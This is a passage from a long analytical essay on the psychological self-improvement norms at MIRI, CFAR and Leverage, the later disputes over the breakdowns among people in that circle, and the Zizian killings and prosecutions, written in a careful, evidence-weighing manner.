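As Taylor remembers it, MIRI's researchers meant to work out a formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge that would help someone build a safe AI. They had to finish before the rest of the world built an AI as capable as a person, which leaders thought would probably happen in less than twenty years. MIRI was tiny, so anyone who joined needed some reason to think it could finish in time. People told her that a large part of MIRI's advantage was that its researchers were "actually trying" and others weren't.

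Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in a 2008 essay, *Trying to Try*. He thought that people who promise to try often aim only to be able to say afterwards that they tried. A graduate student who picks a topic because it will produce a paper may work very hard without trying, in this sense, to make AI safe.

Taylor pointed out that this is a claim about psychology. It implies that people at MIRI could tell when they were really trying, and could get themselves to do so more often. MIRI's supposed advantage was psychological, so working on its researchers' motives was a way to maintain it.

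The claim is partly plausible. Few people worked on the problem in 2015, and someone who chooses a problem for its importance may notice things that a person looking for publishable results will miss. But nobody else can check whether a researcher is making this kind of effort, and it's hard even for the researcher to tell. Someone who makes no progress in a year may have tried wholeheartedly to do something very hard, or may not really have been trying.

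Taylor borrowed Curzi's term "rarity narratives" for stories in which only a small group can do something important. She thought such stories could make a group insular and push people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She didn't want to get rid of them altogether, because somebody has to attempt hard things. She also admitted to having such a story about her own work.

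In 2016 or 2017 she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said "yes". Salamon later clarified that this was some people's plan, and that others usually accepted people who did not change. A one-word answer to a leading question is weak evidence of anyone's policy, and the instructor may have been half joking. Still, Leverage's members were also discussing Musk at about the same time. He is an odd standard for researchers. Nobody knew which of his habits had caused his success, or how much of it came from luck and money, so people could not tell whether they were getting closer.

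### Who debugged whom

Debugging could be modest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pair Debug to Understand, not Fix*, who had learned debugging at CFAR, often listed the post's lesson among the three most useful things they had learned there. They found that telling a partner the solution rarely worked, because it was often wrong in some way and the conversation then got stuck. It worked better to ask whether the partner could remove some part of the problem, since the partner would then find the same solution or a better one.

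This suits two strangers at a workshop, but it is riskier when one of them has power over the other. A junior person can recognise a senior colleague's advice and disagree with it, but will tend to regard their answer to a leading question as their own idea.

Taylor wrote that around MIRI and CFAR, as at Leverage, senior people mostly debugged juniors but also debugged one another, while juniors didn't debug their seniors. Salamon did a lot of debugging. Ben Hoffman, a writer in the same circle who had criticised effective altruism, remarked that "every conversation with Anna turns into an Anna-debugging-you conversation", and Taylor and others recognised what he meant. The more advanced psychologist could call someone "defensive" but wouldn't accept the same remark in return.

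People also talked a good deal about the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages of adult development. Ranking people this way makes disagreement harder, because if a junior person objects to a senior person's diagnosis, the senior can take the objection as a sign that the junior hasn't reached the stage at which the diagnosis would make sense.

Taylor, who never worked at CFAR, heard from others that its staff sometimes mixed debugging with conversations about internal conflicts, including ones that might end with somebody leaving. If true, that would be a serious fault, because a person can't honestly examine their resentment of a colleague while the listener is deciding which of the two should go.

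She was a participant as well as a victim. She wrote that it was very common, for her as well, to have a theory of how other people were broken and which deep principle would fix them. She still thinks most people are broken in some such way, though she would now approach the conversations differently. Nobody paid her to debug anyone. She did much of it in her free time, with friends and a housemate, and spent most of her social life among people who did the same.

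So declining could be awkward even where no manager was involved, because it's harder to refuse to discuss your childhood with a housemate whose friendship began with such conversations than with a boss in a meeting. Taylor also found that she and others grew distant from family and old friends, who didn't understand why the work seemed so important, and this left them fewer people to turn to outside the circle.

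### Shorter timelines

AI timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years earlier than many experts had expected. At an AI conference at Asilomar in California early in 2017, another attendee told Taylor that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years.

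The leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to share this view. One person noticed that his estimates only got shorter, and decided to make the whole change at once. This can be sensible, because someone who can predict which way their opinion will move should move it now. Taylor disagreed with the forecast of five to fifteen years and thought the case for it increasingly absurd. Counted from 2017, the forecast meant 2022 to 2032, and by late 2026 that range looks much more reasonable than she allowed.

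She had better grounds for objecting to how people treated those who doubted that human-level AI was near. Someone in the community told her that if she thought it was a long way off, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument. Others told her that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, endangered the world. They discouraged her from publishing a blog post with her estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that a real discussion among rationalists would bring it closer.

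MIRI also became secretive. Its researchers were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Secrecy can be justified when research is dangerous, but it also reduced the criticism from colleagues that researchers normally use to judge their work. People at MIRI therefore had to rely more on their own sense of whether they were thinking well and really trying.

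At CFAR the change came partly through Salamon. PhoenixFriend, a pseudonymous former insider who commented under Taylor's post, wrote that many employees and volunteers adopted Salamon's shorter timelines almost overnight, and that she put substantial pressure on them to act accordingly. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, didn't experience this but wouldn't rule it out. Salamon recalled leading many people through internal double crux about existential risk, and wrote that they often reacted strongly when they first felt that everyone might die.

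A nearer deadline weakens the case for spending time on self-improvement, even though it makes every hour feel more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends a year working on themselves and is 10% more productive from then on. If AI is twenty years away, they get 19 × 1.1 = 20.9 years of work done instead of 20. If it is ten years away, they get 9 × 1.1 = 9.9 instead of 10, slightly less than if they had skipped the year of self-improvement. Anyone whose timelines shrank that much had a reason to give up long personal projects and get on with the research.

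Taylor wrote that shorter AI timelines sped everything up socially. She began to list the ways other people weren't up to solving the problem, and concluded that solving it was uniquely her job. The pressure she describes came from what she thought would happen if she failed. MIRI did not make her work longer hours, and she had no trouble with an overfull calendar.

### Could people say no?

PhoenixFriend described CFAR more harshly than Taylor did. In their account, employees could hardly avoid being debugged by Salamon and other leaders, who could easily avoid it themselves. Employees who refused to use double crux in a disagreement looked intellectually dishonest, but leaders were considered entitled to refuse. PhoenixFriend concluded that ordinary employees found it hard to keep their minds private and intact.

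Several people who had worked there did not recognise this description. One, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, wrote that he could easily avoid debugging, that when it happened he had usually asked for it, and that colleagues left him alone when he didn't want to talk. He had a deep conversation with Salamon about once every four months, and occasionally debugged her. He also objected to the phrase "rank and file", because CFAR never had more than ten or eleven staff and they took turns leading projects. Sabien remembered fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues in three years, none of which he had pushed for. He had also grown closer to friends and family outside the community in that time.

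These accounts are compatible with PhoenixFriend's if staff had very different experiences, and Salamon's reply suggests that they did. She counted at least three colleagues on whom CFAR had "sort of forced" a lot of debugging, by making it a visible expectation of their job or their regular check-in meetings. She thought this had been wrong and predictably harmful, though none of them had clearly complained. She believed most other staff had not experienced it, but was unsure about a fair number. When another employee described such cases as few and fairly mild, she replied that he was understating both how many there were and how bad some had been.

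Her admission is stronger evidence than anyone's denial, because she had the most to lose by it. Three is also a large number for an organisation with about a dozen staff at a time, although the staff changed over the years. She believed the problem was worse in CFAR's early years and faded as the organisation became more professional and less centred on her. She also warned that people with power easily underestimate what it is like to have none.

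She thought she knew who PhoenixFriend was, and believed they had described their own experience sincerely but generalised too much from it. She disputed some details, including PhoenixFriend's claim that she had talked of "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. She was sure she had not put it that way, and said she had tried to help people notice a quiet desperation they already felt.

The clearest refusal at CFAR involved circling, a group practice in which people say aloud what they notice in themselves and one another as they talk. Sabien recalled that the staff had built up enough trust to discuss very intimate subjects while circling. Then several new employees joined without any introduction to the practice, and CFAR expected everyone to stay just as open in front of them. He stayed away for several months, until CFAR told him he had to come back because circling was part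 of the job. Salamon endorsed his account of circling over her own memory. Sabien was senior and confident, so a new employee would probably have found it harder to stay away.

That also means the fact that he saw little pressure is weaker evidence that there was none. One reader suggested that people may behave better in front of colleagues they expect to object. Another former employee said that staff were officially equal but that there was still a social hierarchy, and that people who felt like victims, including her, tended to end up at the bottom. She still thought CFAR's norms were about as good as those of an average effective altruist organisation. A guest instructor who spent time around CFAR in 2014 and 2015 found that nothing in PhoenixFriend's comment contradicted what he had seen.

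There is much less evidence about MIRI. Sabien, who worked at both organisations, said their cultures were extremely different and objected to people writing "MIRI/CFAR" as if it were one place. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but said the two of them had regularly misunderstood each other. For example, when he said "we" would need some plan for surviving advanced AI, he meant humanity, and she may have heard "MIRI". He did not address what she wrote about debugging.

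### Compared with Leverage

Taylor did not want to argue about which organisation was worse, but many readers did. A CFAR employee estimated that people at Leverage spent at least ten times as many hours debugging their subordinates as people at CFAR did, because debugging took up much of the working day at Leverage and was only occasional at CFAR. He first called Leverage an order of magnitude worse overall, then changed this to "substantially worse" because he had no single measure in mind. He made an exception for urgency, which he thought was greater at MIRI because of its timelines.

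Salamon guessed that this kind of debugging had done about a tenth as much damage per employee at CFAR in its early years as in the part of Leverage where Curzi worked in 2018 and 2019. Such damage can't be measured, but her guess is useful because she was not trying to minimise what CFAR had done.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, warned against the "fallacy of gray", treating everything short of perfect as equally bad. She saw significantly more evidence of bad faith in Curzi's account than in Taylor's. She also thought that MIRI had definitely produced valuable public research and doubted that Leverage had, and she took this difference as some evidence against abuse at MIRI. As she partly conceded, it isn't strong evidence, because a deeply unhealthy organisation can still produce good work.

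The table applies the four strengths of the norm to each group.

| Group or practice | Strength | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's researchers | Encouraged | Not very, since the evidence is mostly Taylor's and nobody has described a refusal |
| Most of CFAR's staff, from about 2015 | Encouraged | Fairly sure, as several former staff say they could decline |
| At least three people at CFAR, probably in its earlier years | Expected | Fairly sure, because Salamon admitted it |
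| Circling at CFAR, for a time | Required, or close to it | Fairly sure, though it rests mainly on Sabien's memory |
| Most of Leverage | Encouraged | Unsure, because two anonymous accounts conflict |
| Leverage's psychology teams | Expected | Fairly sure, given how several members describe them |

A survey of former employees could settle some of this. Salamon offered to supply their addresses if someone trustworthy would run an anonymous survey, but nobody seems to have published results.

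### Why there was no point at which to stop

Until the problem was solved, no researcher could prove that their mind was good enough to solve it. Reluctance to continue didn't settle whether to stop either, because people could treat the reluctance as one more thing to debug.

Yudkowsky's idea of "heroic responsibility" removed another possible limit, because someone who accepted it couldn't stop when their own tasks were done, only when the world was safe. In his Harry Potter story, a character with this responsibility has to see that the job gets done whatever anyone else does, and can't excuse himself by saying that he followed the rules or told a teacher. Taylor later gave this idea, along with "actually trying", as a reason people at MIRI and CFAR took their jobs so seriously.

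The stakes of existential-risk work can make rest look wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks her career raises the chance of saving ten billion people by one in a million, for an expected benefit of 10,000 lives. If working on her mind makes her 1% better at her job, the improvement looks worth another 100 lives. She may work about 80,000 hours in her career, so each eight-hour day seems to save one person. If she believes this, she will find it hard to justify a day off.

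She doesn't have to be especially arrogant to reason like this. If a thousand people each claimed a one-in-a-million chance, their claims would add up to only 0.1%. But the calculation makes several assumptions that are probably false.

It assumes that every extra hour and every extra bit of ability is as useful as the last. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and they produced little more at 70 hours than at 56. Mathematicians probably can't work productively for longer than munitions workers could. If so, the researcher could often take an evening off and still get almost as much done. Self-improvement probably has diminishing returns too.

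The calculation also counts the Friday off only as a loss. If the rest makes her work 1% better on each of the next hundred days, she makes up for the lost day. If she never rests and has to stop working for a year, she loses about 250 working days, or 250 lives by her own estimate.

Her estimate of her influence is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure a chance of one in a million, and the true figure could easily be a hundred times smaller, which would make the 1% gain worth one life instead of a hundred. MIRI might have hired someone nearly as good if she had turned the job down, in which case only the difference between them counts. She might also increase the risk, for example by convincing people that a dangerous design is safe, and then working harder would lead to more deaths.

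Finally, the calculation leaves out the time she spends examining herself. If she spends four hours of a forty-hour week on debugging, she has 10% less time for research, and must become 11% better at it to get as much done as before. Debugging may also make her worse at research. In *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues reviewed research on people who dwell on their distress and its causes, and concluded that the habit deepens depression and makes people worse at solving problems. Debugging, unlike rumination, is supposed to end in a change, but someone who is afraid of her own flaws could easily slip from one into the other. She could not detect a 1% improvement in any case, so she would never know whether the effort had helped.

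### How much can morality demand?

These corrections can make rest the better choice on a particular Friday, but the researcher's wish to rest is still not reason enough. As long as she owes the world whatever would help it most, she must justify each free evening by its effect on her work. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether anyone owes that much.

The modern debate began with Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. From this he drew the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He was writing about famine relief, but the principle applies equally to a researcher who thinks a day's work saves a life, because a quiet day at home is plainly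 less important than a life.

Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that a morality of this kind attacks people's integrity, because it requires them to drop the commitments their lives are built around whenever the sum favours another choice, as if those commitments were just one more item in it. Susan Wolf, in *Moral Saints* (1982), doubted that a person who devoted every hour to doing good would be an attractive ideal, since they would have no time to read novels or learn the oboe. The researcher could answer that 10,000 other lives matter more than whether their own is attractive. This is why Shelly Kagan, who defended the demanding view in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), was unmoved by the complaint that it is too demanding and wanted to know what justifies a limit.

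In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests more weight than a neutral observer would, so they need not always do what is best overall. This works well for ordinary charity but badly for existential risk. Suppose a researcher thinks she could save 100 lives by spending an unhappy year improving herself, and that the year would be as bad for her as losing a fiftieth of a life. Even if she may count her own interests a thousand times over, the year counts as only 1,000 × 1/50 = 20 lives. With stakes this large, any fixed multiplier that sounds reasonable can be too small to let her refuse.

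Liam Murphy's limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) doesn't depend on the size of the stakes in the same way. He argued that people have to do only as much as they would if everyone did their share, and needn't make up for those who do nothing. Preventing extinction would take very little from each person if billions helped. But if two bystanders see two children drowning, and one rescues a child while the other walks off, most people think the rescuer should go back for the second child. The early workers on AI risk thought they were in the rescuer's position, because almost no one else was helping.

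The researcher could also reject the multiplication itself. Derek Parfit defended it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that nuclear engineers should not ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a great many people. That seems right for engineers, who understand their reactors fairly well. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a case where the same reasoning can go wrong, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people otherwise. However unlikely the threat, he can always name a number large enough to make paying look like the better bet. People who refuse may value human lives and still think that such a tiny, made-up probability shouldn't control what they do. The researcher could say the same about her own probability.

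### "Replacing Guilt"

Nate Soares began *Replacing Guilt*, a series of about forty posts on his personal blog, in 2015, the year he became MIRI's executive director. The series therefore shows what the head of MIRI thought about motivation while Taylor worked there. He thought people would do better to stop working from obligation altogether and work for things they care about, and he didn't try to calculate how much they owe.

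He suggested that readers who think they "should" do something imagine dropping the obligation and see whether they still have a reason to do it. If they do, that reason is enough, and otherwise they can stop. He thought guilt was useful only when the prospect of it kept someone from doing something they would regret. Someone who feels guilty every week is suffering the guilt without being deterred by it, and should look for whatever pattern keeps producing the failure.

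Several of his posts apply directly to the researcher's Friday. In one, he advised people to decide how good a piece of work needs to be and then reach that standard with as little effort as possible. In another, he argued that working to exhaustion is no virtue, because what counts is how much you get done over many years. He also thought a person's mood need not match the state of the world, so someone could know that the world is in terrible danger and still enjoy dinner.

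This is good advice for many people who feel they can never do enough, and it addresses the right part of the calculation. The researcher can see the 10,000 lives as a chance to help instead of a debt she works off a day at a time. But Soares still wanted readers to get a great deal done, and much of his case for rest is that it helps them do so. A reader who rests for that reason may still spend the evening wondering whether the rest is helping her get more done.

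He also ended the series by praising desperation, recklessness and defiance. He called them "dubious" virtues because each becomes a vice in excess, and warned that some readers would need the opposite advice. Perhaps the people most likely to read forty posts about guilt are also the most likely to need that warning. And because the series is a programme for changing one's motives, any guilt that remains after finishing it becomes another thing to fix.

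MIRI's leader was publicly telling people not to drive themselves with guilt. Nobody has tested whether his advice helps, and individual readers' gratitude isn't evidence of how it affected MIRI. Taylor worked under him during the same period and was still afraid to write anything even mildly critical of MIRI in case doing so caused harm.

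## 2021–2022: The dispute over what caused the breakdowns

Taylor lost some of that fear in October 2021, when LessWrong readers responded warmly to Curzi's essay about Leverage. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she described her own psychotic break and several other crises among people she knew. Readers soon began to argue about what had caused these crises.

### What Taylor reported

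In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic break, a loss of touch with reality that usually involves delusions or hallucinations. It came after she had taken psychedelic drugs to try to "fix" several deep mental problems at once, an attempt she later called overly ambitious. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers. For several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would harm the people near her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterwards. She described herself as intensely scrupulous in this period, meaning she had a persistent, distressing fear of being morally at fault.

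Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one for a shorter time. Another man, who had attended several CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, took her car and went to jail. Two long-time LessWrong writers had died by suicide. Taylor linked both deaths to scrupulosity, mental self-improvement and a group around Ziz LaSota that had broken away from CFAR's circle.

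She conceded that it was hard to hold MIRI or CFAR responsible for people who had never worked there. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google, and thought she had grown from the experience, mostly by becoming painfully aware of what was wrong with it.

### Alexander's explanation

Scott Alexander thought Taylor had left out the most important fact about these cases. In a comment under her post, he wrote that most, and perhaps all, of the people she described had been involved with LaSota or with Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. According to Alexander, Vassar's circle saw ordinary society as corrupt and traumatising and tried to free people from it through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. He claimed that this made some people paranoid and a few psychotic, and that the circle discouraged them from seeking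 treatment. He thought the cases were connected to MIRI and CFAR only because Vassar found people there.

Alexander said he had no hard evidence for all of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased. He also wrote that he liked Vassar, that many people had worked with him without becoming psychotic, and that nobody needed to ostracise him. But he advised people to refuse if anyone from the circle offered them drugs along with an explanation of why the world is corrupt.

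Alexander then talked to Vassar, who disagreed with him, and added an update to the comment. They agreed that several related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. Some people there had taken up Vassar's ideas, but he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people passed on. Vassar denied this and promised a fuller account. The update considerably weakens Alexander's original claim, which described what Vassar did to people rather than ideas that might have reached them through someone else.

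Some of the people concerned also disagreed with Alexander. Zack Davis, who talked with Vassar a lot between 2017 and 2020, had a psychotic break in February 2017 and wrote that Vassar had nothing to do with causing it. Vassar had at times recommended cannabis and psilocybin, but Davis had always refused. Another person blamed her psychosis on casual drug use and said even Vassar had scolded her for it. The man who went to jail gave Alexander more support. He had filled a notebook with claims that Vassar was God and that Vassar was the Devil. But he had rarely spoken to Vassar, and said his thoughts about him were one medium-sized part of a larger story that included extreme physical and mental stress.

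People who have been psychotic may not know what caused it, and friends of Vassar have a reason to defend him. But Davis had one message from the time, dated 9 October 2017, in which Vassar asked to meet him and compare his breakdown with Taylor's, adding, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is good evidence that Vassar did not regard Taylor's psychosis as a success, and it suggests that he already thought such breakdowns were happening too often.

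### Taylor's reply

Taylor answered Alexander that December in *Occupational Infohazards*. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. She thought MIRI's fear of infohazards had contributed more to her illness than Vassar had.

She had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. A friend who did some teaching at CFAR events had once said that CFAR couldn't legally recommend a certain psychedelic, "but...", and she inferred that people in that circle commonly took such drugs. In the week when she fell ill, she spoke to Vassar for less than an hour. The medicine he suggested for her insomnia made the psychosis worse, though she considered it a reasonable guess. Friends who were in touch with him looked after her at home and then decided she should go to a psychiatric hospital, which she later thought was right.

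This contradicts the claim that Vassar's circle kept people away from treatment, at least in her case. The week at home was still a risk. Max Marshall and colleagues (2005) reviewed research on first episodes of psychosis and found that people who waited longer for treatment tended to do worse, although most of the delays they studied were much longer than a week.

Taylor described in detail how her job had affected her. Her work included thinking about AI strategy, which at MIRI meant considering, among other things, the possibility that someone might build an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, and encouraging her to work out how to put them together. Soares replied that he had not meant to call this likely and had not expected her to produce a working design. The best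 example she could find of MIRI's leaders protecting her mental health on these matters was a referral, which she didn't take up, to Salamon for advice on how to keep secrets.

Her delusions closely resembled this work. She had spent over a year among people who thought that even a blog post might help to destroy the world, and then came to believe that she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind. People usually build delusions out of whatever already occupies them, so the resemblance shows where she got the ideas but is much weaker evidence of why she became ill.

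The timing also complicates her explanation, because she had left MIRI in June 2017, three or four months before the break. The break began with a psychedelic trip, after which she went three nights without sleep and started to hallucinate. Flavie Waters and colleagues (2018) reviewed experiments in which healthy people stayed awake for days, and found that delusions appeared from about the third day. Sleeplessness is also a common early symptom of psychosis, so hers may have been a cause of the break, an effect of it, or both.

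The self-improvement norm is most directly relevant to why she took the drugs. In the months before the break, she was trying to overcome her social conditioning and what she saw as self-deception, and to accept the parts of herself that might be dangerous. She was doing this of her own accord, since she no longer had a manager at MIRI, but she had learned from the people around her to see her mind as urgently needing repair.

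### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The norms and secrecy of MIRI and CFAR | Cases among staff who had little to do with Vassar, and fewer cases after the norms changed |
| Vassar's circle and drugs | Few cases outside that circle, and breakdowns soon after people joined it |
| Earlier vulnerability | Similar trouble before people came to Berkeley |
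| Chance | About as many cases as among other young adults |

Taylor's best evidence for the first explanation is that she had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without talking much with Vassar or LaSota. Neither has told their story publicly, so nobody can check what else happened to them. She guessed, with high uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, but that the general situation mattered more than any individual. Many people worked under the same leaders without breaking down, so the norms cannot fully explain the breakdowns.

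Vassar could have known an unusual number of people who broke down without having harmed any of them. Davis recalled him saying that he sought out people who scored high on psychoticism, a personality trait described by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The trait has more to do with being impulsive and unconventional than with a risk of psychosis, but people who score high on it may still be more willing to experiment on themselves. Vassar also visited Davis in hospital, which Davis found incredibly helpful. A commenter under Taylor's second post pointed out that anyone who repeatedly helps people through breakdowns will eventually be associated with a disaster.

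In the most cautious version of his theory, Alexander accepted part of this. He suggested that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then advised them to take drugs. If so, both their vulnerability and the bad advice would have contributed to the breakdowns.

MIRI and CFAR may have attracted vulnerable people as well. Taylor suspected that MIRI would not have hired her if she had trusted her own judgement over an organisation's, and Salamon had said that CFAR's summer programme for MIRI produced some of its least stable people. Checking whether those who broke down had been ill before would help test this explanation, but their medical histories are private.

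These explanations can be combined. *Vulnerability* (Zubin and Spring, 1977) proposed that people differ in how much stress it takes to make them psychotic, and most psychiatrists now accept some version of this. One LessWrong commenter described how it might have worked here. Many rationalists thought of themselves as good people because they worked on AI safety or effective altruism, and Vassar argued persuasively that the organisations they worked for weren't doing what they said. Someone who believed both things could conclude that they were evil, as several people did during their breakdowns. On this account, Vassar's criticism was dangerous mainly to people whose belief in their own goodness already depended on the work.

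Taylor also noticed that Alexander's theory resembled one that rationalists had just been mocking, the fear among Leverage's members that harmful mental objects could spread from one person to another. If Vassar could make someone psychotic through an intermediary, that fear was less foolish than it had seemed. Alexander admitted that this was "very awkward". He thought that people who believe cults exist already accept that charisma can sometimes overpower judgement, and that this is a much more modest belief than a belief in demons.

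### How many cases would chance produce?

Gregory Simon and colleagues (2017) searched American health records for first episodes of psychosis and found about 86 a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 29. If the circle around MIRI and CFAR contained 300 people of about that age, one would expect about 0.8 cases over three years (300 × 3 × 86/100,000). Taylor described five, counting herself and the man who went to jail. If cases occur independently, the chance of five or more in a group of that size over three years is about 1 in 800.

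The answer depends heavily on the group's size. If the group included all 909 of CFAR's workshop alumni, one would expect 2.3 cases, and the probability of five or more would rise to about 9%, which would not be very surprising.

Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, because Taylor described a social circle rather than a list of members. She also drew its boundary after the breakdowns, and included people because they had broken down. Any large network will look alarming to anyone who starts with its worst cases and counts only the people close to them. Some of the people hospitalised may not have been psychotic, or may have been ill before, so her count may be too high for this comparison. It may also be too low, since people often hide such episodes. The calculation also treats cases as independent, although friends who share drugs and sleepless nights affect one another.

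MIRI's own staff are a better-defined group. If 50 people had worked there, one would expect 50 × 5 × 86/100,000 ≈ 0.2 first episodes among them in the five years from 2017 to 2021. Taylor's account implies at least three, including her own. Chance alone would produce three or more about once in 700 tries. The number of staff is a guess and two of the cases are hearsay, but even with 100 staff it would happen only about once in 100 tries. If Taylor's information is right, chance is therefore a poor explanation for the MIRI cases. MIRI could have had this many because it hired vulnerable people or because it put its staff under too much strain.

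### Harm in comparable programmes

Psychologists have measured how often other kinds of intensive self-examination hurt people. The best-known study is of encounter groups, popular around 1970, whose members told one another frankly what they felt. In *Encounter Groups: First Facts* (1973), Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles followed about two hundred Stanford students through eighteen groups that met for some thirty hours each. They counted a student as a casualty only if the student was still worse off months later and the group seemed to be the cause. Sixteen students met this standard, about 8% of those who started.

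The risk depended a good deal on the leader. Charismatic leaders who challenged members aggressively and pushed them to reveal themselves did the most damage, while some groups had no casualties. Leaders were bad at noticing who had been hurt, and other members noticed more reliably. The students who came to harm tended to start with lower self-esteem and higher hopes of being changed.

This is relevant to debugging at MIRI and CFAR, where the people who led the conversations often later judged how they had gone. One former CFAR employee said he would expect a hundred hours with some of his colleagues to do a person no harm at all. With three other colleagues, he would want to be sure the person had plenty of support, because those colleagues' effects on people varied so much, for better and worse. CFAR's study of its workshops could easily have missed a harmed minority, since it reported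 average changes, and a group can improve on average while one member in twelve gets worse.

Large-group awareness trainings are commercial courses in which a leader addresses a hundred or more people for several long days. In 1977 Leonard Glass and colleagues described five people who developed psychotic symptoms after taking est, one of these courses. Case reports cannot show how common such reactions are. Jeffrey Fisher and colleagues (1989) later compared participants in est's successor, the Forum, with similar people whom the participants had nominated, and found no lasting harm and hardly any lasting benefit. But rare reactions are easy to miss, because even if none of a hundred participants breaks down, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

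Estimates of how often meditators have unwanted effects depend mostly on how researchers ask. Miguel Farias and colleagues combined 83 studies in *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies* (2020) and estimated that about 8% of people had some unwanted effect, most often anxiety or depression. The figure was about 4% in experiments and 33% in studies that observed or surveyed meditators. Many of these effects were milder than those Lieberman and his colleagues counted.

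So it would not be surprising if years of working on one's own mind hurt a minority of people at any organisation, even without secrets, Vassar or AI. But most of the harm in these studies was far less serious than psychosis. The Stanford students also spent only thirty hours in an encounter group, and nobody had told them that humanity might die out if they failed to improve.

### The group around Ziz LaSota

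LaSota and her friends shared the aims of the self-improvement norm but thought CFAR had become corrupt. According to Taylor, they tried to free one another from social conditioning so that they would act without restraint on their deepest values. They believed each human brain contains two people, one in each hemisphere, who can have different genders and conflicting interests. One might care about all sentient life while the other was selfish. To separate the two, they tried to put half of the brain to sleep at a time by resting with one eye open. Dolphins sleep this way, but nobody has shown that people can do it at will, and someone who keeps trying is likely to lose a lot of sleep.

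Taylor wrote that one of the two people who died by suicide had been experimenting with this practice and had come to believe that the two halves were in conflict. Another LessWrong user reported that this person was in Poland at the time and not with LaSota. Taylor thought the group attracted very scrupulous people and did nothing to ease their scruples. She also blamed leaders of the wider community, who she said had encouraged LaSota to seriously consider whether her effect on the future would be "net negative".

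In 2019 LaSota and some associates wore masks and handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event. Administrators of the camp hosting it called the police, who arrested LaSota and the associates. The deaths that made the group notorious began three years later, so CFAR's workshops were at most a remote influence on them.

Six people died violently between November 2022 and January 2025. In November 2022 an associate of LaSota's was killed during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. At the end of that year someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, Michelle Zajko, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone killed Lind, and days later Border Patrol agent David Maland and another associate, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont. Seven people were facing charges in three states in January 2026, according to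 WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The press usually calls the group "Zizians", a name LaSota rejects. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, her lawyers told a court that she denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

The prosecutions were still going on in late 2026:

- In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder over the shootout, and prosecutors want the death penalty, according to Newsday. Her lawyer said in July that he had waited 18 months for the government to share its evidence, as Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reported. The defence also doubts the accounts that law enforcement officers gave of the shooting, according to Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*. On 28 September the court held its first hearing in the case for more than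 a year, which Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, described.
- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with two counts of first-degree murder over her parents' deaths, as Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, reported. They do not think she acted alone, according to Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged*. LaSota faces a charge of obstructing the investigation.
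- In California, associates of the group face a separate murder case, which had stalled by January, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026).
- In Maryland, the state charged LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. A trial planned for early 2026 slipped to June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer, as Fortune (2026) reported. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun while a fugitive, and will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

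## 2015–2026: How journalists, scholars and other observers have judged the norm

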